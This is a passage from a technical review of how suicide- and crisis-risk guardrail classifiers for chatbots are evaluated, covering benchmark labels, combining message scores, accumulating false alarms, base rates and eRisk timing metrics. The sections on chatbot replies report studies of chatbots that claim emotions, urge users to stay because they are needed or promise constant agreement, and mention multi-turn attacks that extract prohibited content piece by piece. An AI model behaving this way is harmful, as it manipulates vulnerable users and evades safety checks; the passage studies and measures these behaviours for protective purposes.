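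| Ideation | 83% | 74% | 65% | 64% |
| Behaviour | 78% | 39% | 23% | 66% |
| Attempt | 100% | 100% | 41% | 57% |

The model that used time order was better at recognising users with ideation and supportive users, while the model without it found more of the users with suicidal behaviour or an attempt. Gaur and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much the users' posts varied. Users with ideation moved up and down between levels of risk, so the order of their posts was informative. Users with an attempt wrote at much the same level throughout, and those with suicidal behaviour repeated the same phrases, so pooling their posts lost little information.

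The most worrying error was classifying users with suicidal behaviour as supportive. The model with time order did this for 42% of them, compared with 20% for the other model. A guardrail that made this mistake would treat someone in serious trouble as someone offering help.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the two models also had different architectures and only one of them scored individual posts. A cleaner test would give the same model each user's posts in chronological order and then shuffled. The groups were also small. About 50 users had the attempt label, so the difference between 41% and 57% sensitivity is roughly eight people. The label could also refer to a past attempt, so a model that identified these users had not necessarily identified people in danger at the time.

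The results are still a reason not to assume that a guardrail can use a model of change in place of a search for strong signs of risk anywhere in the history. A user who has been at high risk since the first message may show no change.

### Alert and Confirm marks in CRADLE-Dialogue

In CRADLE-Dialogue, the set of 600 dialogues that Byun and colleagues generated with GPT-5, clinicians marked up to two points for each crisis:

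- **Alert** is the earliest ambiguous sign of a possible crisis. The label records only whether the crisis seems to be ongoing or past, because the type is often still unclear.
- **Confirm** is the first turn where the type of crisis is explicit, such as self-harm or domestic violence.

General distress does not count as an Alert. In the birthday-dinner conversation, the poor sleep and the failure to reply to friends would probably get no label. The Alert could fall on message 7, where the user expresses hopelessness, or on message 9, where the user says the family would manage fine without them. The Confirm could fall on message 11. With two marks, annotators don't have to choose a single onset, and an evaluator can measure separately whether a classifier detected the first hint and whether it detected the disclosure.

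For each dialogue, GPT-5 was told whether the crisis should emerge in turns 1 to 3, in turns 4 to 6, or from turn 7 onwards. The dialogues average 15 turns, counting both speakers, so a "late" disclosure can come as early as the user's fourth message. In every dialogue the user talks to another person, who may be a friend, a therapist, a teacher, a doctor, an official or someone online. This person responds to the user's problem and often asks about it. A chatbot asked for a shopping list may do neither, which leaves the classifier with less text about the problem.

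Of the 600 dialogues, 417 contain a Confirm, 226 contain an Alert, 203 contain both and 160 contain neither. So the clinicians marked no earlier ambiguous sign in 214 of the 417 dialogues with an identifiable crisis, or about half. According to these labels, no classifier could have given an early warning in those dialogues, however well it used the history. The share may be different in real conversations, since GPT-5 decided how each user would lead up to the disclosure.

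Byun and colleagues gave language models each dialogue one user message at a time, along with the earlier turns and the model's own earlier labels. The dialogue-level score measures whether a model found the right labels anywhere in the dialogue, and the turn-level score measures whether it put each label on the right message. The table shows micro-F1, which pools all labels before calculating F1, so common labels count for more than rare ones.

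| Model | Whole dialogue | Exact turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.1 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.6 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.0 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, further trained on similar dialogues | 68.9 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.4 | 43.8 |

Every model did worse when the turn had to match. Byun and colleagues conclude that the models are not yet reliable enough for real-time crisis intervention. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

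The scores may also understate how well the models would work as guardrails. A label one message too early counts as a false alarm at that message and a miss at the right one, just like a label that comes far too late. Metrics built for timing can distinguish these errors. The models also had to identify the type of crisis and whether it was ongoing. Claude, GPT-5.1 and one of OpenAI's open models each labelled around 20 ambiguous early signs as passive suicidal ideation. This counts as an error, but a service that used the labels only to decide whether to respond would have flagged these messages at the right time.

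Alerts were the hardest labels. For signs of an ongoing crisis, Claude had the best F1, at 49, and GPT-5.1 reached 37. The clinicians often disagreed about these signs as well. When their labels were compared with each other in the same way, their F1 was between 32 and 59, a range that includes Claude's score. The comparison isn't direct, because Claude was scored against the final labels, after colleagues had settled the disagreements. Still, a model could hardly be expected to score 90 on signs that trained clinicians place so differently.

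High sensitivity alone is weak evidence of good detection here. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, found 65% of the labels at the exact turn, slightly more than Claude's 63%. But it also flagged about a quarter of the user messages that had no label, and its F1 was only 33.

Further training on 3,058 other dialogues that GPT-5 had written and labelled raised Qwen3-32B's exact-turn score by 7.6 points, mainly because the model missed fewer early signs. Some of this gain may come from learning how GPT-5 builds up to a disclosure, since GPT-5 also wrote the test dialogues.

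In one published error, the user writes "I'm officially 100 days clean today." The clinicians marked this as an Alert for a past crisis, because celebrating being "clean" implies an earlier problem. None of the six models in the published comparison gave it a label. The message has no negative words and a happy tone. Missing it would probably do little harm that day, but a classifier that had detected the past crisis could correctly interpret a later "I slipped."

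In the other, the user wants to report something and wishes they had called the police before. They say that an ex-partner "was abusing me", that they lied about it to their family and doctor, and that they are now stuck because no records exist. The clinicians labelled this as ongoing domestic violence, but all six models labelled it as past. Byun and colleagues think the models relied on the past tense and overlooked signs elsewhere in the conversation that the situation continued.

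Three of the six had at least marked the user's first message as an early sign of an ongoing crisis. A service that relied on any of the other three and responded only to current danger would have reacted to neither the first message nor the disclosure. But the user never says in the published lines that the abuse is continuing, so the label depends on an inference that other clinicians might not make. It would be safer to ask the user whether the abuse is continuing, and a classifier could support this with a label for "unclear whether ongoing", which CRADLE-Dialogue does not have.

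### How much of a chat a model needs to see

In a live conversation, a classifier has to assess risk using only the messages sent so far. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *SuiChat-CN*, using Chinese group chats from 20 public Telegram groups about suicide. They searched for messages with words directly or indirectly linked to suicide and added the messages around each one, which gave 13,312 segments with an average of 19 messages and four or five participants. Three psychology graduate students, assisted by language models, assigned each segment to one of six classes: no risk, depressive emotion, suicidal ideation, suicidal behaviour, suicide attempt, or incitement and verbal aggression.

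Wang and colleagues then tested language models on the first 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of each segment, and on the whole segment. The models recognised segments without risk after 30%. They became much better at recognising depressive emotion and suicidal ideation as they saw more of the segment. They did poorly on suicide attempts, the most serious class for the person concerned, until they had seen most of the segment. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against the assumption that urgent signs appear at the start.

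The early success on segments without risk is weak evidence that a model can detect risk. A model that has seen nothing alarming will tend to answer "no risk", which is right for those segments, but it would give the same answer if an attempt had not come up yet.

The way the team built the segments also delays recognition. They extended each segment outwards from a suspicious message, so the first 30% will often end before that message appears. This affects every class and doesn't explain why attempts took longer to recognise than ideation, but it means the percentages can't be read as typical delays in real chats. Even with the full segment, the six models that Wang and colleagues compared in detail correctly classified between 45% and 82% of attempts.

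In another test, the models saw only the suspicious message, without the surrounding chat. Most did worse, but usually not by much. When the models were given examples, macro-F1 fell from 76.4 to 73.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 72.0 to 69.2 for GPT-5, while GLM-5.1 improved slightly, from 71.1 to 72.3. The team had chosen these messages for their wording, so each one contained a clue. The test is therefore weak evidence about conversations in which no single message stands out, where the loss could be much larger.

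Context can also lower the estimated risk. In one segment, a participant used explicit words about dying, but a friend's reply made clear that the participant was annoyed about losing a game, and the experts rated the risk as low. A classifier that scores each message separately would probably raise a false alarm in this case.

### Patterns in the chatbot's replies

The labels so far describe what people write, but a chatbot's replies can also contribute to drift. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "hidden conversational escalation" for replies that gradually deepen a user's distress without containing anything explicitly harmful. Its detector tracks how likely the chatbot is to use certain emotional words as it writes a reply. On a test set of dialogues labelled safe or harmful, the detector reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.67, compared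 with 0.59 for Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier. However, it measures changes within a single reply, so this result doesn't show that it can follow escalation across a conversation. Park and colleagues also warn that an empathetic reply mentioning hopelessness can look like a harmful one.

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at whole conversations and built detectors for eight kinds of chatbot behaviour that could plausibly contribute to psychological harm. Four are ways the chatbot presents itself, such as claiming to have emotions or a body. The others include urging the user to stay because the chatbot needs them, portraying itself as better than human relationships, and promising to always agree with the user.

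The detectors found at least one of the behaviours in about 15% of 6,237 replies, which came from 705 conversations in a study of people whose chats showed signs of delusional thinking. In a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations, the figure was 1.5%.

The detections clustered. After a reply in which the chatbot claimed to have emotions, the next reply was 3.6 times as likely as the average reply to contain such a claim. After a reply urging the user to stay, the next was 7.3 times as likely to do the same, and the other behaviours Akpinar and colleagues could measure fell in between. Different behaviours also tended to occur in the same reply. They suggest monitoring how detections repeat and combine, because a single detection means little. They stress that a detection is not evidence that a user came to harm, and nobody has yet linked these patterns to what happened to the users.

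Risky replies can also cluster in certain conversations without becoming more frequent as those conversations continue. Suppose that in one conversation out of ten, the chatbot claims to have emotions in half of its replies, at random, and never does so in the other nine. Across all replies, the rate is 5%. After one such claim, the chance of another in the next reply is 50%, ten times the average, although the claims don't become more frequent over the course of any conversation. To find out whether risk is growing, an evaluator would have to compare early and late replies within the same conversation, or the same user's conversations from one week to the next.

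## From message scores to a verdict on the conversation

Developers often test guardrail classifiers message by message, but a classifier that does well on single messages may do poorly on whole conversations. A longer conversation gives it more chances both to detect risk and to raise a false alarm.

### The inference from messages to conversations

The simplest way to get a conversation-level verdict is to flag the conversation as soon as one message reaches the threshold. Someone who expects this to work because the classifier is accurate on messages is relying on four premises:

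1. The classifier is accurate on individual messages.
2. Every risky conversation contains at least one message that is risky on its own.
3. The classifier catches at least one such message in each risky conversation.
4. A classifier that rarely flags a safe message also rarely flags a safe conversation.

Even if the classifier is accurate on messages, the other premises can fail.

A conversation can indicate risk even if no single message does, because some weak signs matter only together. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. Machine-learning researchers often assume that a sequence is positive if and only if at least one of its parts is. Wang, Li and Metze (2018) apply this assumption to sound recordings in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*. It makes sense there,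 because a recording contains a train horn only if the horn sounds at some moment.

In the birthday-dinner conversation, no message reaches the threshold before message 11, and the user could send another hundred messages like the first ten without triggering a flag. If annotators judge each of those messages in isolation and label it safe, a classifier can match all their labels and still miss every conversation of this kind.

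Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give this failure a formal definition. A conversation shows "conversational risk accumulation" if it meets three conditions:

- The conversation as a whole is risky.
- Every turn scores below the threshold when the classifier sees only that turn.
- A scoring function that also takes the earlier turns into account reaches its own threshold at some point.

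The last condition excludes conversations whose text gives no sign of the risk, such as the recipe request from a user with undisclosed suicidal thoughts. Mishra and colleagues study users who extract prohibited content from a chatbot piece by piece, but the definition fits users in distress equally well.

The premise that the classifier catches at least one risky message is more plausible, because one catch per conversation is enough. The system in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* found only 57% of risky turns but 92% of risky conversations. If misses were independent, a classifier that catches 57% of risky messages would catch 92% of the conversations that contain three of them, since 1 − 0.43³ is 0.92. In practice, misses probably cluster, because a classifier that misreads one user's irony may miss all of that user's risky messages.

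### How false flags add up

If a classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of safe messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a safe conversation of *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The larger MindGuard model wrongly flags 3.1% of safe messages at the threshold where it catches 90% of unsafe ones. Farinhas and colleagues tested it on conversations averaging 17 user messages.

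| User messages in a safe conversation | Chance of at least one false flag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% |
| 17 | 41% |
| 50 | 79% |
| 100 | 96% |

To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over a 17-message conversation, the false alarm rate per message would have to fall to 0.3%. Lowering the threshold to catch weak signs would raise that rate.

False flags can also make a classifier look better than it is. A classifier that missed every risky message but wrongly flagged 3.1% of safe ones would still flag about 40% of risky conversations that contain 16 safe messages. An evaluator who checks only whether a risky conversation received a flag would count these as successes.

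The 41% figure depends on errors being independent, but a classifier that wrongly flags one message from a crime novelist will probably flag others. If errors were perfectly correlated within each conversation, the classifier would flag every message in 3.1% of safe conversations and none in the rest.

A mixture of rates is more realistic. Suppose one safe conversation in ten is about a sensitive topic and has a false positive rate of 22% per message, while the other nine have a rate of 1%. The average is still 3.1%, but about 24% of 17-message conversations would have a false flag, including nearly all of those about sensitive topics. Fewer people would see a needless response than with a uniform rate, but people discussing sensitive topics would see it repeatedly.

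False positives also accumulate in repeated medical screening. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* models a test with 98% specificity that people take every two years from the age of 50. By 74, about 18% of people healthy at 50 would have had a false positive. In *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, the estimated risk of a false positive over ten mammography visits was 45.2% for women with a history of a lump and 17.2% for those without, so false positives were concentrated in the first group.

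Some evidence suggests that errors cluster in chatbot conversations too. The system in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* wrongly flagged about 4% of safe turns. Conversations averaged 14 turns, so independent errors would have put a false flag in more than 40% of safe conversations, but only 15% had one. Clustering may not explain the whole gap, because the 4% includes safe turns in risky conversations. If false flags were more common there, the rate in safe conversations would have been lower than 4%.

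The same system left 85% of safe conversations unflagged when they had up to 10 turns, 86% at 11 to 18 turns and 83% at 19 or more. If errors on different messages were independent, this share would fall as conversations got longer. However, the confidence interval for the longest group runs from 57% to 95%, so a substantial fall is still possible.

This system's second stage, a reasoning step that reviews each flag, can remove many false flags. On single prompts from a public dataset, it cut the false positive rate from 10.0% to 1.6%, while sensitivity fell only from 88.8% to 87.7%. If errors were independent, that would reduce the share of safe 17-message conversations with at least one false flag from 83% to 24%. On posts from CRADLE Bench, the false positive rate fell less, from 7.5% to 5.9%.

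### Ways to combine scores

A service can use the scores of earlier messages instead of judging each score separately. The table applies four rules to the birthday-dinner conversation and to a harmless chat in which every message scores 0.05.

| Rule | When it raises a flag | Dinner conversation | Harmless chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | One message reaches 0.5 | Message 11 | Never |
| Number of flags | Three messages have reached 0.2 | Message 7 | Never |
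| Decaying sum | The running total reaches 0.5 | Message 7 | Never |
| Probability of at least one risky message | The probability reaches 0.5 | Message 6 | Message 14 |

**Highest score.** This is the rule from the start of this section. It works for explicit disclosures, but weak signs never add up.

**Number of flags.** Counting flagged messages requires a threshold below 0.5, because only one message in the dinner conversation scores that high. A fixed count also becomes easier to reach as a conversation gets longer. If 5% of harmless messages score 0.2 or more, independently of each other, at least three messages will reach that score in about 5% of harmless 17-message conversations and 88% of harmless 100-message conversations.

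With a **decaying sum**, the service keeps 80% of the previous total after each message and adds the new score. The harmless chat's total never exceeds 0.25, however long the chat lasts. But the rule can miss signs that are far apart, because older scores shrink with each message. After ten more messages, the mention of poor sleep contributes only 0.02.

**Probability of at least one risky message.** This rule treats each score as the probability that the message is risky. It multiplies the probabilities that each message is safe and subtracts the result from 1:

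P = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ)

For the first six messages of the dinner conversation, the calculation is:

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.51

A flag at message 6 is early enough to be useful, but that message is only a request for a shopping list. After message 5 the probability was 0.49, and almost any message would have pushed it over the threshold. In the harmless chat, P is 1 − 0.95¹³ = 0.49 after 13 messages and 0.51 after 14, so the rule flags a user who has shown no sign of risk.

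The scores may not be real probabilities. A score of 0.05 for a request for a recipe would mean that one such request in 20 is risky, which is far too high. The formula also assumes that the messages are independent. Someone who mentions the same sleepless night four times has given one piece of evidence, but four scores of 0.20 produce a probability of 0.59. Wang, Li and Metze found the same weakness in speech recognition, where scores of 0.02 at each of 130 moments combined to 0.93. They conclude that the formula suits only short sequences.

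Averaging the scores avoids this growth but hides disclosures. After message 11, the average in the dinner conversation is only 0.21, because ten lower scores dilute the 0.90. A weighted average also can't turn several weak signs into a strong one, because it can't exceed the highest score in it. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on chatbots, rejects weighted averages for multi-turn risk. Its formula adds the highest score to measures of how persistent the risk is and how many categories of risk have appeared. A version for suicide risk could give more weight to poor sleep, withdrawal and hopelessness together than to three complaints about sleep.

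All these rules use only the message scores and ignore the words. The user from the previous section mentions poor sleep, then asks about a new home for their dog and about a will. Another user mentions poor sleep, then asks about dog food and about a tax form. If both users' messages score 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, any such rule must give both users the same verdict.

A model that reads the whole history can tell them apart, but only if its training labels distinguish them. MindGuard reads the earlier messages, but its labels concern what the current message adds. Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that signs that don't call for action on their own can together indicate higher risk, and that their classifiers may underestimate gradual patterns.

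The cut-offs in the table happen to suit the dinner conversation. To compare the rules fairly, an evaluator would have to choose each rule's cut-offs on one set of conversations and test them on another.

### Conversation length as a confound

Of the four rules, only the decaying sum can fall as a conversation continues. With the others, a classifier whose scores contain no information about risk can look perfect if the risky conversations are longer than the safe ones. Suppose it gives every message a score of 0.05, and the test set contains risky conversations of 20 messages and safe ones of 5. The probability rule gives 0.64 for every risky conversation and 0.23 for every safe one, so at a threshold of 0.5, sensitivity and specificity are both 100%.

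Mishra and colleagues found a real example in CoSafe, a public dataset of attacks on chatbots. Its 750 gradually escalating conversations each have three user turns, and the other 1,050 each have one. Counting turns alone gives an area under the ROC curve of 1.0. Their formula, which combines changes of topic, disclosed information and declining refusals, reached 0.9999.

They then compared the same 750 conversations with 132 ordinary chats that also had three user turns, and the area fell to 0.083. The formula ranked the ordinary chats as riskier because its score rises when the topic changes, and ordinary users change topic often. Length may not explain the whole fall, since many of the original one-turn conversations were direct attacks and the ordinary chats that replaced them were harmless.

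The team also built a benchmark in which every conversation has eight user turns and each risky one has a safe counterpart on the same topic. The formula scored only 0.60 on this benchmark. A small neural network trained on it scored 0.99, but only 0.83 on a paraphrased version, so the network had partly learned the original wording.

Tests should therefore match safe and risky conversations for length, in both messages and words, and preferably for topic. The word-count check suggested earlier for forum data also works here, and can be repeated with message counts. If either count alone gives an area under the curve well above 0.5, length still predicts which conversations are risky.

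A matched test set doesn't show how often a classifier will wrongly flag conversations in ordinary use. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on an expanded version of their benchmark, one version of their network flagged 80% of ordinary chats and another flagged 100%. Evaluators also need a large sample of ordinary conversations, with their natural range of lengths, to set the threshold and estimate the false positive rate.

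### When most flags are wrong

The base-rate problem from the opening section also affects conversation-level verdicts. In tests on simulated conversations, the system in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85%. If it monitored 100,000 conversations and 0.15% of them were risky, it would flag 138 of the 150 risky conversations and about 14,980 of the 99,850 safe ones. Only about 0.9% of its flags would be correct.

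The result depends heavily on specificity. The table keeps sensitivity at 92%.

| Specificity | Flags per 100,000 conversations | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15,120 | 0.9% |
| 95% | 5,130 | 2.7% |
| 99% | 1,140 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 240 | 58% |

These figures are only illustrations. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate for explicit indicators among weekly users, and the share of conversations with such indicators may be quite different. A broader definition of risk would give a higher figure. The specificity of 85% comes from conversations about mental health, and the system would probably raise fewer false alarms in chats about recipes or spreadsheets.

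The likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of risk. Here it is 0.92 / 0.15, or about 6. Spittal and colleagues found ratios of 6 to 10 for algorithms that predict suicide and self-harm. Among people leaving hospital after self-harm, 16% of whom harm themselves again within a year, 53% to 66% of flags from algorithms with those ratios would be correct. A classifier might therefore work well in a crisis service and still produce mostly false flags in a general chatbot, where fewer users are at risk.

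Accuracy targets from clinical research are also a poor guide for chatbots. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, mention a review that judged suicide prediction studies against targets of 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity. A chatbot with 50% specificity would flag half of all safe conversations.

If 0.9% of flags are correct, there are about 108 false flags for each correct one. A response to flags is therefore worthwhile only if it does more good for the one user at risk than harm to the 108 others combined.

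A gentle question could meet this standard, because asking someone how they are coping is usually a small burden and the answer provides new evidence. Suppose the service asks all 15,120 flagged users, and their answers identify 90% of those at risk and clear 95% of the rest. About 124 users at risk and 750 others would remain flagged, so 14% of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that the answers don't repeat the classifier's mistakes. Some users at risk will say they are fine, and Morrin also warns that frequent interruptions can seem intrusive and drive users away.

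A banner is easy to ignore, which limits both its harm and its benefit. If it appears in 15% of conversations, users may stop noticing it before they need it. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes a similar danger in clinics, where staff who receive too many false alarms can develop "alarm fatigue".

The same paper reports an economic analysis of suicide prediction in US primary care. At a specificity of 95%, safety planning with follow-up phone calls was cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would later attempt suicide. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, required 1.7%. Some forms of help can therefore be justified even when the predictive value is low. But these percentages refer to future attempts, while the 0.9% for the chatbot refers to conversations with signs of risk, and most of those users may never attempt suicide.

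Calling emergency services is unacceptable at this level of accuracy because it would send responders to 108 people who had shown no risk for every one who had, and some of those visits could be frightening or dangerous. Human review before each call would help, but if 900 million weekly users had one conversation each, reviewers would have to check about 136 million flags a week. Even a specificity of 99.9% would leave about 2 million. An emergency response also needs evidence of immediate danger, which a general "risky" verdict doesn't provide.

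### Messages or conversations as the unit of evaluation

Morrin argues for evaluating the whole dialogue because a score for the final message doesn't show where risk first appeared or how it grew. Many multi-turn tests also stop after five turns, while harmful spirals can continue for hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin wants researchers to check short tests against longer, clinically realistic conversations.

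A single verdict per conversation would lose much of the same information. One user may become distressed early and recover after calling a friend, while another gets steadily worse until the end, yet both conversations count as risky. Morrin therefore also asks for turn-by-turn results and suggests grouping dialogues by how they develop, as psychotherapy researchers do. For acute hazards, Morrin would keep the checks on individual responses.

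The main argument for message-level scores is that a service has to act at a particular message. It can't use a verdict that the dinner conversation was risky to decide whether to respond at message 7 or message 11. Farinhas and colleagues designed MindGuard's labels for this decision, but they also recommend treating message-level signals as inputs to a continuing assessment.

Message-level labels also provide more data, but not in proportion to the number of labels. The MindGuard test set has 42 unsafe messages from only 17 conversations. Messages from the same user tend to be easy or hard to classify for the same reasons, so the 42 messages aren't independent tests. Evaluators should calculate margins of error by resampling whole conversations. With 17 risky conversations, each additional miss lowers conversation-level sensitivity by about 6 percentage points.

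Accuracy on conversations doesn't guarantee accuracy on messages either. Wang, Li and Metze trained two systems to detect sounds using only labels for whole recordings. One combined its scores by taking the highest, and the other used the probability rule. They identified the sounds in a recording almost equally well, with F1 scores of 50.1 and 49.6. But the system with the probability rule scored individual moments so low that it was poor at detecting when a sound occurred. A guardrail trained only on conversation-level labels could have the same problem.

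*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) evaluates chatbots' replies at both the message and conversation levels. A language model scored each reply together with the user message before it, and the average of these scores closely tracked the score for the whole conversation. This suggests that message-level scores can summarise a chatbot's general behaviour well. It is weaker evidence that they can detect users at risk, because an average can be accurate across many conversations and still hide a single disclosure.

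The paper acknowledges that its turn-level scores can't show how earlier messages change the meaning of later ones. Scoring each turn together with all the preceding turns would address this, but for a conversation of 100 turns, the model would have to process 5,050 turns instead of 100, unless it could reuse earlier computation.

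## Measuring whether a warning comes in time

Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on when a conversation is flagged. A classifier that flags every risky conversation only at the last message can score perfectly on both and still be of little use. Early-detection researchers therefore combine accuracy and delay in a single score. The most common of these scores count delay from a user's first message, although whether a warning is late depends on when the risk began.

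### The eRisk task

In the yearly eRisk competition, a server sends each team the writings of many Reddit users in chronological order, one round at a time. After each round, the team decides for every user whether to raise an alarm, and the server sends the next round only after receiving these decisions. An alarm is final, but a team that has not raised one for a user can wait for more evidence until that user's writings run out.

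Each user has one label for the whole history, which doesn't show when the depression began. Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich (2018), in *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications*, explain that the depressed users in the 2017 data had mentioned a diagnosis in a post, and that nobody could verify the diagnosis. In the 2025 test data, the depressed users' threads spanned about 1,695 days on average, or more than four and a half years. An alarm at the eighth thread is early in such an archive, but it may come years before or after the illness.

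### The early risk detection error

Losada and Crestani proposed the early risk detection error (ERDE) in 2016. The score is the average penalty across all users, so lower is better.

| | Alarm after *k* posts | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed user | *lc*(*k*) × *c*ₜₚ | *c*_fn |
| Control | *c*_fp | 0 |

The cost of a correct alarm depends on the delay through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

*lc*(*k*) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(*k* − *o*))

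Here *o* is a deadline, usually 5 or 50 posts. The value is close to 0 well before the deadline, 0.5 at the deadline and close to 1 a few posts after it. eRisk 2017 set both *c*_fn and *c*_tp to 1, so a very late alarm receives about the same penalty as a missed user. According to *Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text* (2020), this was because late detection can have serious consequences. eRisk set the penalty for a false alarm to the share of depressed users in the test data, 52 of 401, or about 0.13.

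The table applies ERDE to the birthday-dinner conversation from the opening section, assuming that the user is labelled as at risk.

| Alarm at message | What the user has just written | Cost, deadline 5 | Cost, deadline 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for ideas for the dinner | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Mentions poor sleep | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 6 | Asks for a shopping list | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 7 | Says that nothing is going to get better | 0.88 | 0.00 |
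| 11 | Says that they are thinking of killing themselves | 0.998 | 0.00 |
| Never | | 1 | 1 |

With a deadline of 5, an alarm at message 1 scores best, even though the user has shown no sign of risk by then. An alarm at message 7, where one of the three clinicians placed onset, receives almost the same penalty as no alarm. With a deadline of 50, no alarm in the conversation is penalized for lateness, even one at message 12.

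A classifier could only raise the alarm at message 1 by luck or by flagging nearly everyone. eRisk's penalty for false alarms is too small to discourage the second strategy. Suppose a share *q* of users is depressed and the penalty for a false alarm is also *q*. Flagging nobody gives an ERDE of *q*. Flagging everybody at the first post, with a deadline of 5, gives *q*(1 − *q*) + 0.02*q*, which is lower, and therefore better, whenever more than about 2% of users are depressed. For the 2017 data, flagging everybody gives 0.115 and flagging nobody gives 0.130.

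Real results show the same weakness. Each pair of rows below compares two runs on the same test data, one that raised many false alarms and one that was much more accurate. The 2017 figures come from *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez, 2019), the 2022 figures from *An End-to-End Set Transformer for User-Level Classification of Depression and Gambling Disorder* (Bucur, Cosma and colleagues, 2022), and the 2025 figures from *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025).

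| Test data | Run | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | F1 | ERDE, deadline 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, depression | Naive Bayes | 14% | 100% | 0.24 | 0.106 |
| 2017, depression | SS3 | 42% | 77% | 0.54 | 0.110 |
| 2022, gambling | BLUE | 26% | 98% | 0.41 | 0.015 |
| 2022, gambling | UNED-NLP | 81% | 94% | 0.87 | 0.020 |
| 2025, depression | Lotu-Ixa | 15% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 2025, depression | HIT-SCIR | 77% | 94% | 0.85 | 0.09 |

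The naive Bayes classifier flagged about 90% of users and still had a slightly better ERDE than SS3, which Burdisso and colleagues had designed for the task. In the gambling task, BLUE ranked ahead of UNED-NLP despite raising roughly 225 false alarms to UNED-NLP's 18 or so, because BLUE's median correct alarm came at the first post and UNED-NLP's came at the third.

### Attempts to repair ERDE

Some early critics objected to the way eRisk released its data. In 2017 and 2018, each round contained a tenth of a user's posts, which could be one post or 200. Trotzek and colleagues calculated that a perfect system, which flagged every depressed user and nobody else after the first round, would have scored an ERDE of 0.1060 with a deadline of 5. A system that found only the 18 depressed users with the fewest posts, and missed the other 34, would have scored 0.1061. The organisers have released posts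 one at a time since 2019, which removes this distortion.

Trotzek and colleagues proposed replacing the number of posts with the percentage of the user's posts read so far, so that users with long and short histories count equally. Parapar and colleagues object that nobody knows in advance how much a user will write, so the score should not depend on it. In the dinner conversation, with a deadline of 50%, an alarm at message 11 of 12 gets a penalty of almost 1. If the user goes on to ask for recipes for another 12 messages, the penalty for the same alarm drops to 0.02, although the warning came no earlier.

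*Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (Thompson and Errecalde, 2025) suggests another fix, which is to give each user a separate deadline based on their behaviour. In the paper's task, all users gambled and some were at high risk, so there was often little to detect in the first few posts. A deadline of 5 posts therefore penalised systems for waiting for more evidence.

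An evaluator could set the deadline four messages after onset, so that an alarm exactly at onset receives a penalty of only 0.02. The penalty for the alarm at message 11 in the dinner conversation would then be 0.50 with onset at message 7, 0.12 with onset at message 9 and 0.02 with onset at message 11. This scores alarms delayed to gather evidence much more fairly. However, an alarm at message 1 would still receive practically no penalty with any of the three onsets, so the change does not discourage premature alarms.

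### Latency-weighted F1

Since 2019, eRisk has also reported a score based on a proposal by Sadeque and colleagues, which multiplies F1 by a factor for speed. A correct alarm after *k* posts gets a penalty:

penalty(*k*) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−*p*(*k* − 1)))

speed = 1 − the median penalty of all correct alarms

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

An alarm at the first post has no penalty, so a perfect system scores 1. False alarms lower F1, so flagging everyone no longer scores well when few users are at risk. In the 2025 data, Lotu-Ixa's run falls to 0.25, while HIT-SCIR's stays at 0.82.

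The problem returns when many users are at risk. In the gambling task that Thompson and Errecalde entered, 83 of the 160 test users were at high risk. Of the 38 runs, the one with the best ERDE at a deadline of 5 had published scores identical to those of a system that flags every user. Its latency-weighted F1 was 0.677, well above the 0.506 of the run that ranked first officially, by macro-F1. Test sets for guardrail classifiers often contain as large a share of risky conversations.

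The speed factor also fits chats badly. The organisers set *p* to 0.0078, based on the 2017 data, so the penalty reaches 0.5 only after about 142 posts. In the dinner conversation, the alarm at message 11 has a penalty of 0.04. If an evaluator chose a larger *p*, so that the penalty reached 0.5 at message 12, the penalty would be 0.46 for the alarm at message 11 and 0.29 for the alarm at message 7, but the baseless alarm at message 1 would still have none.

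Using the median hides slow alarms. If a system finds 51 users at their first post and another 49 after 300 posts, its speed is a perfect 1. The calculation also leaves out users the system never finds. One run in 2025 found about 1% of the depressed users and had a speed of 1.00. Its F1 was only 0.02, but a ranking by speed alone would have placed it among the best.

### Results from eRisk 2025 and 2026

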